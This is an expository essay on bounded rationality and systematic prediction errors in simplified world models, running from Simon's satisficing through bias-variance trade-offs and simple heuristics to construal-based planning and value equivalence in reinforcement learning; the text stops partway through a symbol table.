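# Systematic distortions in the simplified world models of bounded learning agents

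## Simon's account of bounded choice and the simplified model

An agent that chooses between actions needs a way to predict what each would lead to. The part of the agent that makes these predictions is its world model. People, firms and learning programs have too little data, memory and computing power to hold a complete model of their surroundings, so they use simplified models that omit variables, merge situations that differ or drop causal links. Some of the resulting predictions will be wrong, and the errors may not average out, because they can recur in the same direction or in the same kind of situation. Economists, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied such errors, and much of their work goes back to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who wrote on administration, economics and, from the mid-1950s, artificial intelligence.

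Simon met the problem in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935, while he was studying how the city ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly, and the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the recreation programme was for. Yet they argued continually over how to divide money between upkeep and play supervisors. Simon (1978) recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, that the method in economics textbooks was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. The two officials couldn't do this, because nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either produced. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children play together with adult guidance.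 Each man's spending made sense given how he pictured a playground, but each picture left out most of what the other contained.

### What maximisation demands

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon broke the textbook account of choice into its elements. His example of selling a house can illustrate all of them.

| Element | In the sale of a house | What maximisation demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
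| $A$: the available actions | Every way of selling, and keeping the house | Knowledge of all of them |
| $\mathring{A}$: the actions the agent considers, a subset of $A$ | The few ways the owner has thought of | No gap between $\mathring{A}$ and $A$; otherwise the agent finds only the best of what came to mind |
| $S$: the possible outcomes | Each price on each date, or no sale | An exact description of every one |
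| $V(s)$: the payoff of outcome $s$ | What each price and date is worth to the owner | One scale that ranks any outcome against any other |
| $P_a(s)$: the probability of outcome $s$ if the agent takes action $a$ | The chance of 16,000 dollars by June if the owner advertises now | A definite figure for every outcome of every action |

With all this in hand, the agent works out the average payoff of each action, weighted by probability, and takes the action for which

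$$\sum_{s} P_a(s)\,V(s)$$

is largest. There are simpler versions. If every action has a single known outcome, the agent just picks the best outcome. A very cautious agent can follow the max-min rule and pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Max-min does away with the probabilities, but the agent still needs the full list of what might happen and a payoff for each entry.

None of these rules allows for consequences the agent failed to foresee, and Simon knew of no evidence that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity. This argument is weaker than it may sound, because he admitted that introspection could not rule out an unconscious mind that calculates better than the conscious one, and he based his own alternative on what he called "casual empiricism". But the difficulty doesn't depend on psychology alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded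 Rationality* repeats an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. The person lacks no facts about the world, but to comply with the theory they would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

### Selling a house, playing chess

Suppose the owner of the house regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. This figure is the owner's aspiration level, the standard that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner refuses those below the aspiration level and takes the first that reaches it. Searching until an option meets a set standard, and then taking it, is called satisficing. The word first appeared in a 1956 paper, a year after the idea. Fiori (2011), in *Forms of Bounded Rationality*, usefully describes satisficing as a way of halting a search.

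Simon gave two answers to the obvious objection that a rule counting both 16,000 and 25,000 dollars as "satisfactory" ignores any sensible owner's preference for the larger sum. First, the owner often has to accept or refuse one offer before the next comes in. Second, if extra money matters less and less above a certain amount, a payoff that jumps from 0 to 1 at that amount may be a fair approximation of the real one.

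But where does the 15,000 come from? Simon showed in an appendix that an owner with enough information could calculate the right acceptance price for each day. It equals what the owner can expect to get by refusing today and choosing well from then on. With one offer a day, this comes to

$$d(i) = E\big[\max(y_{i+1},\, d(i+1))\big],$$

where $d(i)$ is the acceptance price on day $i$, $y_{i+1}$ is the next day's offer and $E$ stands for the average over possible offers. The owner solves it backwards from a final day on which the house must go. To take invented numbers, let each offer be equally likely to fall anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars. On the final day the owner accepts anything, and gets 15,000 on average. So on the day before, the owner should hold out for 15,000. Half of all offers clear that bar, and those that do average 17,500, which makes the prospect worth 16,250.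 That is the right acceptance price one day earlier still.

The calculation is short, but it requires the distribution of offers for every future day. The owner no longer needs that information once the price is set. In Simon's account, a seller who lacks it computes no probabilities. The seller assumes there is some price at which the house will certainly sell by a certain date, starts high, and raises or lowers the price in response to offers until one meets it.

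Aspiration levels move in the same way in other choices. They rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they aren't, which tends to guarantee that the agent eventually finds a satisfactory one. An agent can also keep its standard and widen the set of actions it considers. Simon tried a problem on students and friends in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were very reluctant to choose among the options given, and tried to invent safer ones. Satisficing also works when goals have no common unit. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

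Chess shows how much computation these simplifications can save. Suppose White is choosing a 20th move. White looks for clearly won positions some moves ahead and picks a move that leads to one if Black cooperates. White then checks Black's other replies, and if one lets Black escape, tries another move. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each side, allows about $10^{24}$ legal variations. Simon tried this method on two middle-game positions and roughly estimated that he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations. The saving depends on the player being able to recognise a good share of the won positions as clearly won.

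A chess player's simplified view of the board can also be wrong. In a draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) described an attacker who judges a position by one part of the board and treats the rest as fixed. The opponent defeats the plan by attacking elsewhere. The shortcut usually works because play on one wing tends to have little effect on the other, but it fails when the effect is significant. Simon mentioned this case in passing and left it out of his formal model.

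### World model, policy and transition probability

The attacker is wrong about what will happen, whereas the house owner may predict the offers perfectly and still be indifferent between 16,000 and 25,000 dollars, because the owner's payoff, $V(s)$, is coarse.

For a single choice, the agent's world model is its own version of Simon's $P_a(s)$. When choices follow one another, what an action leads to also depends on the situation in which the agent takes it. The transition probability, usually written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. In the invented house sale, if the situation is "unsold, with one more day to come" and the action is "hold out for 15,000", the transition probabilities to "sold" and to "unsold, on the final day" are each one half. An owner who thinks that winter offers will look like spring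 offers has merged two situations, and will have wrong transition probabilities for at least one of them.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The calculating owner's policy is a schedule of acceptance prices, one for each day, while the satisficer's may be a single instruction to take the first offer of $15,000 or more. A policy need not contain predictions, but the agent may have used them to arrive at it.

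Simon sketched how an agent might acquire its world model. At first it knows so little that, as far as it knows, any action might lead to any outcome. It then looks for satisfactory outcomes and gathers information only about the part of the model that involves them, for example by taking an action and seeing what happens. Most of the model never needs filling in, so the standard the agent uses to choose also affects what it learns. For example, an owner who would be content with 15,000 dollars and gets it from the first buyer learns nothing about the other buyers.

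### The principle of bounded rationality

The phrase "bounded rationality" does not occur in the 1955 paper. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) traces it to Simon's 1957 collection *Models of Man*. There Simon stated the principle that the mind's capacity for complex problems is "very small compared with the size of the problems" it would have to solve for objectively rational behaviour, or even for a reasonable approximation to it (quoted in Barros, *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*). Bounded rationality is then choice that is reasonable given the agent's information and computing capacity. Simon's encyclopedia entry *Rationality, bounded* (2008) names the same two limits, knowledge and computation. According to Fiori, Simon thought computers were subject to similar limits.

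An agent in this position simplifies its model of the situation until the model is within its computing capacity, and then behaves rationally with respect to that model. Simon ended the 1955 paper by noting that the simplified model differs from reality, and that the differences help to explain how organisations behave.

An observer can predict what a perfect maximiser will do from its surroundings and goals alone, as Simon remarked in his Nobel lecture. To predict a bounded agent, the observer also needs to know the agent's model of the world, and therefore how the agent built it. Simon (1986), in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics*, distinguished the real world from "the actor's perception of it". In practice, an observer may not be able to learn all of this.

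There is some evidence that the way people build a simplified model visibly affects the result. In a 1958 study that Simon described in the lecture, he and a colleague, Dearborn, used data on businessmen who had read the same case about a company and named its main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. Since they had all read the same case, the difference must have come from the readers, mostly from their own business experience. The study was small and looked only at how people describe a problem, so it does not show that the executives would have acted differently.

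Barros argues that "bounded rationality" mostly describes what an agent cannot do, and that the term is popular partly because it is so unspecific. I think this criticism of the phrase is right, and it is a reason to ask in each case which simplification the agent has made.

Many economists instead treat the bounded agent as a maximiser that takes into account the time and effort of searching and thinking. In George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, the buyer of a used car keeps looking until another look costs as much as it is likely to save. Simon replied that such a buyer would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that was already too complex to work out. He conceded that, in the long run, aspiration levels that adapt to experience might lead to the same choices as optimal search. His reply seems decisive against Stigler's theory as an account of how buyers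 think. It has less force against using an optimal-search model only as a benchmark, and Simon's own appendix on the house provides such a benchmark.

### Two routes, and the environment

In his Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways for an agent to make decisions when full optimisation is out of reach. He had seen both in management science, the field that designs decision procedures for firms. The agent can simplify its model of the world until an optimum is computable, and then compute it, or it can keep more of the real world in the model and settle for a satisfactory choice.

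Simon's example of an optimum in a simplified world came from work with Holt, Modigliani and Muth on factories that face uncertain orders. A firm can keep production and employment steady by paying to hold stock, but finding the best balance generally takes very heavy computation. The four assumed that every cost was quadratic, meaning roughly that it grows with the square of the distance from some ideal level. The best rule then becomes a simple linear formula, and the firm needs to know only the expected value of future sales. So a firm that is sure of selling 1,000 units should produce the same amount as an otherwise identical firm with equal chances of selling none or 2,000. This is exactly right in the simplified world but, as Simon himself said, at best satisfactory in a real one, where running out of stock may cost far more than having some left over.

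Simon held that neither route is better in general, and that which does better in a given case has to be calculated. The result depends partly on the environment. The chess shortcut, for example, worked because of how won positions are distributed in the game. In his 1956 paper *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon imagined a simple animal looking for food on a mostly bare surface with scattered small heaps of food. The animal sees only a short distance. It wanders until a heap comes into view, then goes to it and eats. It has no map and never compares heaps. Its chances of survival depend on how densely the food is distributed, how far it can see and how long it can go between meals. The ability to plan would add little to its chances where food is plentiful, but the same simple rule will lead it to starve if the heaps are too far apart.

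## When an error counts as a systematic distortion

Simon's foraging animal makes no predictions, so it can starve without making a prediction error. An agent with a world model makes predictions, and many will be wrong even if the model has no flaw. A systematic distortion is a prediction error that has a stable direction or location and does not average out over repeated cases. Applying this definition requires specifying which cases count as repetitions.

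Let a case $x$ be a situation together with an action, let $m(x)$ be the agent's prediction of some quantity, and let $Y$ be the value that actually follows. If the prediction is a probability, $Y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The model has a systematic distortion on a class of cases $C$ if

$$E[\,m(X) - Y \mid X \in C\,] \neq 0,$$

where the average runs over all cases in $C$ and the model stays fixed. The sign of the average is the direction of the distortion, and $C$ is its location. Noise is prediction error that varies from case to case and averages to zero. An observer must also be able to tell whether a case belongs to $C$ before seeing the outcome. Otherwise every forecaster would have a distortion, since the cases in which a prediction turned out too high always have a positive average error.

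The house owner who expects winter offers to look like spring offers has a systematically distorted model if spring offers are higher. The owner's predictions are too high every winter and too low every spring, so the errors depend on the season even if they average to zero over the year.

### Three hard cases

Noise in the data can become a distortion in the model. Suppose an owner sees four winter offers, all from unusually generous buyers, and uses them to predict winter offers for the next ten years. The offers were high by chance, and another owner might have met four stingy buyers. But the first owner's predictions will be too high every winter, so they contain a distortion by the definition above. The error averages out only across many owners who learn from separate samples. An observer who knows only that owners learn from four offers cannot tell whether a particular owner's predictions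 are too high or too low.

A forecast can be right on average and still convey little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning has an average error of zero. Now suppose the barometer reads low on a quarter of days, and it rains on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. The forecast is still right on average, but it is 60 percentage points too low on low-barometer days. This error is a systematic distortion for an observer with a barometer, who can predict when it will occur. If an observer has no way to tell the two kinds of day apart beforehand, the same error reflects only ignorance.

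A bad outcome does not refute a forecast that gave it a low probability, and it may not even if it happens twice. Suppose an insurer estimates that a town has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and the town floods twice in ten years. If the estimate is right and the years are independent, the probability of two or more floods in that time is about 0.4%. An insurer with 1,000 such towns should therefore expect about four of them to flood at least twice in a decade. A critic who picks out one town because it flooded has chosen which cases to count after seeing the outcomes, so a fair test counts the floods in all 1,000 towns.

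### Squared bias, variance and noise

Statisticians have a standard way of splitting a learner's average error into parts. Let the outcome in case $x$ be $Y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the true average and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The learner draws a sample $D$ of past cases and fits a model to it, which then predicts $\hat f_D(x)$. A different sample would have given a different prediction. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the average prediction over all samples of the same size. For a given $x$,

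$$Y - \hat f_D = \varepsilon + (f - \bar f) + (\bar f - \hat f_D).$$

Now square both sides and average over samples and new outcomes. The cross terms all vanish, because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the sample, $\bar f - \hat f_D$ averages to zero by the definition of $\bar f$, and $f - \bar f$ is a constant. This leaves

$$E\big[(Y - \hat f_D)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar f - f)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f_D - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

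Bias is the average error of learners of the same kind across the samples they might get. Variance measures how widely individual learners scatter around that average, and the owner who met four generous buyers is part of this scatter. The last term, noise, is error that no model can remove.

The house sale shows why a learner might accept some bias. Suppose offers average 15,400 dollars in spring and 14,600 in winter, and single offers in either season have a standard deviation of 2,000. One owner keeps a separate average for each season. Another keeps one average for both, which centres on 15,000 dollars and is therefore biased upwards by 400 in winter and downwards by 400 in spring. In units of 100 dollars, the noise is $20^2 = 400$ and the squared bias of the merged model is $4^2 = 16$. The variance of an average is the noise divided by the number of offers in it, so the merged average,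 which contains twice as many offers, has half the variance.

| Offers seen in each season | Separate averages: bias² + variance + noise | One merged average: bias² + variance + noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 + 100 + 400 = 500 | 16 + 50 + 400 = 466 |
| 25 | 0 + 16 + 400 = 416 | 16 + 8 + 400 = 424 |
| 100 | 0 + 4 + 400 = 404 | 16 + 2 + 400 = 418 |

With $n$ offers per season, merging adds 16 to the error and removes $200/n$, so the merged model predicts new offers better when the owner has seen 12 or fewer offers per season. The gain is small because most of the error is noise. With four offers per season, the typical miss falls from about 2,240 dollars to 2,160.

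The same thing happens with curves. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, invented a place where temperature follows a cubic curve over the year and drew samples of 30 noisy readings from it. Quadratic curves are biased here because they cannot match a cubic, while polynomials of degree 10 can and so have no bias. The quadratics still predicted better, because the degree-10 curves also fitted the noise in each sample. Cubic curves predicted best, but to choose them a learner has to know or guess that the true curve is cubic.

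### Simple rules against fitted ones

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) contains some of the early evidence that such cases occur with real data. A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. Regression chooses the weights that best fit past data, and Dawes called a model "improper" if its weights come from somewhere else, for example if they are all equal. In one study, faculty at the University of Oregon had rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. The predictors were a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. An equally weighted sum of the three standardised predictors correlated .48 with the ratings. The correlation was .38 for regression weights fitted to half the students and tested on the rest, and .19 for the admissions committee's judgements, though Dawes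 could use only 23 students for the committee figure.

Dawes listed five studies, but two used the same 90 Illinois students and another had no regression result on new cases, so only three samples allow a comparison between equal weights and regression. Equal weights predicted better in Oregon and slightly better in Illinois (.60 against .57). Regression predicted better in a sample of 861 psychiatric patients (.46 against .34). Dawes thought that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights, and these results mostly fit that rule. The psychiatric sample had about 78 patients for each of its 11 test scores, while the Illinois sample had 9 students for each of its 10 predictors.

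The Illinois data also show noise in human judgement. Graduate students who predicted the 90 students' grades achieved an average correlation of .33. Linear models fitted to the judges' own predictions achieved .50, because a model applies the judge's weights consistently. Yet models with random weights of the right sign did as well, at .51. So inconsistency lowered the judges' correlations a lot, and their particular weights seem to have added nothing. Correlations don't measure every distortion, however. Raising all of a judge's predictions by half a point would leave the correlation unchanged.

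Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the early studies tested regression on new cases but did not test equal weights this way. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 by comparing regression with two simple rules on 20 data sets. Each task was to say which of two things scores higher, for instance which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and ignores their weights. Take-the-best checks the cues one at a time in order of validity, which is how often a cue is right when it favours one option. It stops at the first cue on which the options differ and picks the option that cue favours. Regression fitted the known data best, but both simple rules beat it on new data, averaged over the 20 sets. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues per decision, while tallying and regression used 7.7.

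Take-the-best has also done well against more elaborate methods. In 2003 Chater and colleagues compared it with a neural network and other nonlinear learners at judging which of two cities is larger. It matched or beat them when the methods trained on up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind with more data. However, the test included the training cities, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size. But in an artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built so that take-the-best has no bias, a variant that accounts for dependencies between cues still predicted better. The variant had lower variance there, while take-the-best had lower variance in another environment. Bias contributed little to the difference in performance in either environment.

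A firm that uses the hiatus heuristic treats a customer as inactive if the customer has bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months. *Taking Heuristics Seriously* (Gigerenzer, 2016) describes a test in which Wübben and von Wangenheim compared this rule with the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates purchase and dropout rates from past data. The rule correctly classified 77% of an airline's customers and 83% of a clothing retailer's, compared with 74% and 75% for the model. The two tied for an online CD retailer.

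*Recency: Prediction with Smart Data* (Artinger, Kozodi and colleagues, 2018) extended the contest to 60 data sets on shopping, weather, sport, crime and other subjects. The rule had the best average accuracy but came first in only 60% of the sets. If its advantage came from low variance, it should have been greatest in small samples, but no such effect appeared. The rule's lead was smaller where other variables added predictive power to recency (the time since the last event), although this effect was weak in the comparison with random forests, which average many decision trees. So recency often already carries the information that the rule ignores, and the rule has little bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because random forests that used recency alone also did worse than the rule.

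Studies of customer behaviour disagree about whether simple rules predict better than complex models. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* reports that the Pareto/NBD model outperformed heuristics at three tasks, including identifying active customers. Outside marketing, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that a recency rule forecast flu more accurately than Google Flu Trends, a system built on big data. There is good evidence that simple rules can outperform complex models, but whether they do in a given case needs to be tested.

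### Is a biased simplification an error?

Psychologists have argued about which errors count as systematic distortions since the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began publishing experiments on heuristics, the rules of thumb people use in judgement. The experiments mostly showed people breaking a law of logic or probability, and "bias" came to mean a departure from such a norm. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, object to the traditional view that heuristics save effort at the expense of accuracy. They belong to the ecological rationality school, which judges a heuristic by how well it works in a particular environment.

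Kahneman and Tversky's approach is most convincing where the right answer depends on neither the environment nor the amount of data. Someone who thinks "rain and wind tomorrow" more likely than "rain tomorrow" is wrong in every climate, and the mistake can't be justified as a way to reduce variance. Judgments influenced by irrelevant factors are a similar case. Artinger and colleagues cite a study of the Eurovision Song Contest in which songs performed later received significantly higher scores. Unless the later songs are better, the jurors' scores are distorted in favour of songs performed later. More data reduces variance but not bias, so an owner who still merges the seasons after 100 offers in each can no longer defend the habit as a response to scarce data.

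The ecological school's best argument is that the fitted model an agent could actually build may predict worse than a simple rule. Every simple rule is deficient compared with the full truth, but the agent doesn't have the full truth. A manager who uses the hiatus rule violates the norm of weighing all available information, because the rule ignores purchase frequency, spending and how the two are related. Gigerenzer calls the readiness to diagnose biases without checking whether they do harm the "bias bias". He accepts that finely tuned models are better when all outcomes and probabilities are known, as in roulette. His claim concerns uncertain and changing situations, where such models may fit the past too closely.

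The two approaches disagree about tornadoes. In 1976 Kunreuther found that people overreact to natural disasters and attributed this to their reliance on recent events. Artinger and colleagues reply that recency predicts tornadoes well. This answers only part of the criticism, because people could still expect far more tornadoes than occur even if a recent tornado is a good sign of another.

Part of the disagreement is about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the normative standard for evaluating a judgement from prescriptive advice, which also takes account of what the agent can do. The merged model of house offers has a distortion of 400 dollars by the normative standard of accurate prediction, but it is still the better of the two models to recommend to an owner who has seen four offers per season. So a systematic distortion need not be a mistake on the agent's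 part. Whether people use their simple rules in the environments where those rules work well remains an empirical question. We can't answer it from the contests above, because they tested how well the rules do on data sets, not how people choose between rules.

### What it means to anticipate an error

Behavioural economists in Kahneman and Tversky's tradition often describe people as predictably irrational. An observer might predict an error in more than one way, and each requires different knowledge.

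Sometimes the observer can derive the direction of the error from the agent's known limit. An owner who merges two equally common seasons will be wrong in each by half the difference between their average offers. The observer can work this out without a record of past errors, but must know that the owner merges the seasons and that spring offers are higher. Without the second fact, the observer can tell that the errors in the two seasons will have opposite signs, but not which will be positive. The derivation also gives only the error shared by owners who merge the seasons, so the observer can't tell from it that one particular owner learned from four generous buyers.

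An observer can use a record of past errors to detect a systematic distortion, even if nobody knows the cause, by expecting the old error to continue. This takes a lot of data when outcomes are noisy. With a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars, the observer needs about 100 winter offers before an average error of 400 dollars is two standard errors from zero. The method also fails if the environment changes, or if the prediction affects the outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain guests to tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets a small tip. The waiter's record shows no error, but the waiter may be wrong about what those guests would have paid for good service. A distortion about an action that the agent never takes does not appear in the agent's own record.

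Finally, an observer may be able to explain an error only after it has happened. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that one-word labels such as "availability" and "anchoring" replaced exact models of how people judge. If an owner's forecast is too high, "availability" can explain it by saying that a recent good offer came easily to mind. If the forecast is too low, "anchoring" can explain it by saying that the owner stuck to an earlier low figure. Since one label or the other can explain either error, the labels don't predict which will occur. Dawes advised clinical psychologists to write down their predictions about patients in advance, so that hindsight could not alter the record. The same precaution works for claims about distortions if the observer writes down both the direction of the error and the class of cases before the outcomes are known.

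## Which details a limited agent leaves out

To predict an agent's errors, an observer has to know what its simplified model omits. Cognitive scientists and reinforcement learning researchers have proposed that a well-adapted agent keeps the details that matter to its choices and drops the rest. A cyclist's map and a driver's map of the same town omit different details, and neither user loses much. Such an agent still makes wrong predictions, but mostly about things that make little difference to it. It isn't obvious that people simplify this well, since the executives in Simon and Dearborn's study mostly saw the problems of their own departments.

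### The value of a construal

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) worked out how a planner with limited capacity should simplify a task. Their planner chooses which parts of the task to represent, a choice they call a construal. In most earlier accounts of planning, including Simon's work with Allen Newell, the planner represents the whole task and saves effort by examining fewer sequences of moves.

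A construal is a set of cause-effect relations. Someone rearranging a living room might represent that pulling the coffee table moves it, but not that backing into the couch will make them stumble. Suppose the task contains $N$ relations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$, and each one assigns a number to every possible step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ by action $a$. A construal $c$ is a subset of these relations, and the agent's world model is their product:

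$$P_c(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{1}{Z(s,a)} \prod_{\phi \in c} \phi(s, a, s').$$

Dividing by $Z(s,a)$, the sum of the products over all possible next situations, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent leaves a relation out, it predicts as though that cause had no effect. It then finds the policy $\pi_c$ that is best in the simplified world and follows it in the real one. The value of the representation is

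$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c),$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is the payoff the policy earns under the real transition probabilities and $C(c)$ is the number of relations in the construal. The person who ignored the couch makes a plan that looks fine and then stumbles, which lowers $U$.

An invented maze shows how the two terms trade off. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The direct route to the goal takes 8 steps and a detour takes 12, but obstacle A blocks the direct route. Obstacle B is in a corner that neither route passes through.

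| Obstacles in the construal | Resulting policy | Real payoff | Cost of holding it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Direct route, into A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| B | Direct route, into A | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A | Detour | −12 | 1 | −13 |
| A and B | Detour | −12 | 2 | −14 |

The figure of −100 arises because the basic model never revises its construal, so the agent pushes against A forever. Ho and colleagues discount each later step by 1%, which limits the cost of an endless series of steps to 100. (The table ignores the small effect of the discount on the detour.)

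The best construal contains only A. An agent that uses it predicts that it could walk straight through B. This prediction would fail every time, so it is a systematic distortion, but the error does no harm because the agent's policy never has it try. Obstacle A belongs in the construal even though the agent never goes near it, because A is the reason for the detour.

### The maze experiments

Ho and colleagues then tested whether people simplify mazes in this way. In the first experiment, participants used arrow keys to move a dot to a goal on an 11-by-11 grid. Each of the twelve mazes had a plus-shaped wall in the centre and seven obstacles, all in plain view. After each maze, participants rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle. Of the 194 people who finished, 161 met the criteria the researchers had registered beforehand.

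The model gives each obstacle a probability of being in the construal. The best construal is nearly always selected, because a construal that is better by a single step is about 22,000 times as likely to be selected as the alternative. Obstacles whose probability was one standard deviation higher received awareness ratings 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers divided the 84 obstacles into high and low groups, once by probability and once by awareness rating, the two groupings had a correlation of .52.

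In this experiment, an obstacle's distance from the participant's path was a better predictor of the ratings than the construal model, so people might just remember what they passed. Dropping distance from a statistical model of the ratings worsened its fit by 1,080 points on the AIC, a standard measure of fit, while dropping the construal predictions worsened it by 499.

The researchers therefore designed four "critical" mazes in which some obstacles, like A in the invented maze, mattered to the plan but lay far from the best path. The obstacles disappeared after the first step, so participants had to plan ahead. Of the 156 people in the analysis, 78 took a recall test in which they saw two possible positions and said which one had held an obstacle. For each increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high. Dropping the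 construal predictions worsened the fit by 112 points, compared with only 6 for dropping distance. These mazes provide better evidence than the first experiment because they separate an obstacle's relevance from its closeness to the best path.

The researchers used two control groups to test whether looking or moving could explain the recall results. In one, 88 people saw the same patterns for as long as the planners had studied them, but watched for a red dot instead of planning. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a planner's path, so they made the same moves without planning. Both groups answered the same recall questions as the planners. After the researchers accounted for the control groups' answers, the construal predictions still helped to explain what the planners remembered.

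Because memory tests come after planning, Ho and colleagues also observed planning as it happened. They hid the obstacles and let participants uncover them one at a time with the mouse before moving. This version had 167 participants on the initial mazes and 179 on the critical ones. In both groups, participants were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the model predicted they would consider, and they looked at them for longer.

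Together, the experiments are strong evidence that people attend to the obstacles that are relevant to their plans. Ho and colleagues also conclude that people "optimally balance" complexity and usefulness. The data support this less well, since people's attention can track the predictions of an optimal model without being optimal. We can reasonably infer from the model that people would wrongly predict what happens at a forgotten obstacle, but the experiments didn't ask anyone to make that prediction.

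### Value equivalence

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. It often learns a world model from data and plans with it. The traditional method is to choose the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, but the agent may then use much of its capacity on details that are irrelevant to its rewards. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm and colleagues (2020) argued that a limited agent should accurately model only what it needs for planning.

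The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A planner typically starts with a rough estimate $v$ of these values and improves it by repeated updates, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a policy $\pi$, the updated value of situation $s$ is

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the transition probability. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal V$ if they give the same update in every situation, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$.

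The house sale shows how wrong a value-equivalent model can be. Suppose the owner must accept tomorrow's offer, which will be 10,000, 15,000 or 20,000 dollars with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. If the owner values each offer at its amount in dollars, the update gives 15,000. A simplified model in which every offer is exactly 15,000 gives the same result, although it predicts the wrong offer half the time. But if the owner has a debt of 18,000 dollars and cares only about repaying it, an offer of 20,000 is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The true model then gives a value of one quarter and the simplified model gives zero, so whether the two models are equivalent depends on how the owner values the offers.

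Grimm and colleagues proved that only the true model remains if $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal V$ every value function. With finitely many situations, the reason is simple:

- Take a policy that always picks action $a$ in situation $s$, and a value function that is zero everywhere. The update is then just $r(s,a)$, so an equivalent model must have the correct reward.
- Keep the same policy, but let the value function be 1 in one situation $s'$ and 0 elsewhere. The update is now $r(s,a) + p(s' \mid s,a)$. Since the rewards already agree, the transition probabilities must agree too.
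- Repeat this for every $s$, $a$ and $s'$. There is nothing left on which the models could differ.

Each policy or value function that the agent can leave out removes some of the conditions its model must meet, so the set of acceptable models grows or stays the same. An agent with few goals and few policies to compare can therefore simplify its model a lot.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up by the same group, drops the requirement on single updates and requires only that a model get the final value of each policy right. If a model does this for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same situation), then the best policy in the model is also best in reality. This condition is sufficient for good choices but not necessary. For example, the construal that contains only A gives the wrong value to any policy that pushes against B, but still leads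 to the best route.

Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps to explain the success of several artificial systems, including MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. MuZero learns its own compressed description of the situation and predicts how that description changes, rather than predicting the raw images it receives.

### How many bits to keep

An agent may be too limited to hold even a value-equivalent model. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, deal with this case by using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. In their version the environment takes the place of the message, and loss of accuracy means error in the value updates. The smallest amount of information that the agent has to keep is

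$$\mathcal R_k^{\Pi,\mathcal V}(D) = \inf_{\widetilde{\mathcal M}\,:\; \mathbb E_k[d_{\Pi,\mathcal V}(\mathcal M^\star, \widetilde{\mathcal M})] \le D} \mathbb I_k(\mathcal M^\star; \widetilde{\mathcal M}).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $\mathcal M^\star$ | The true environment, about which the agent is uncertain |
| $\widetilde{\mathcal M}$ | A simplified model that the agent could try to learn instead |
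| $k$ | The current episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish |
| $\Pi$, $\mathcal V$ | The policies and value functions for which the model should be accurate |
| $d_{\Pi,\mathcal V}$ | The largest squared difference between the two models' value updates, over all situations and all members of $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ |
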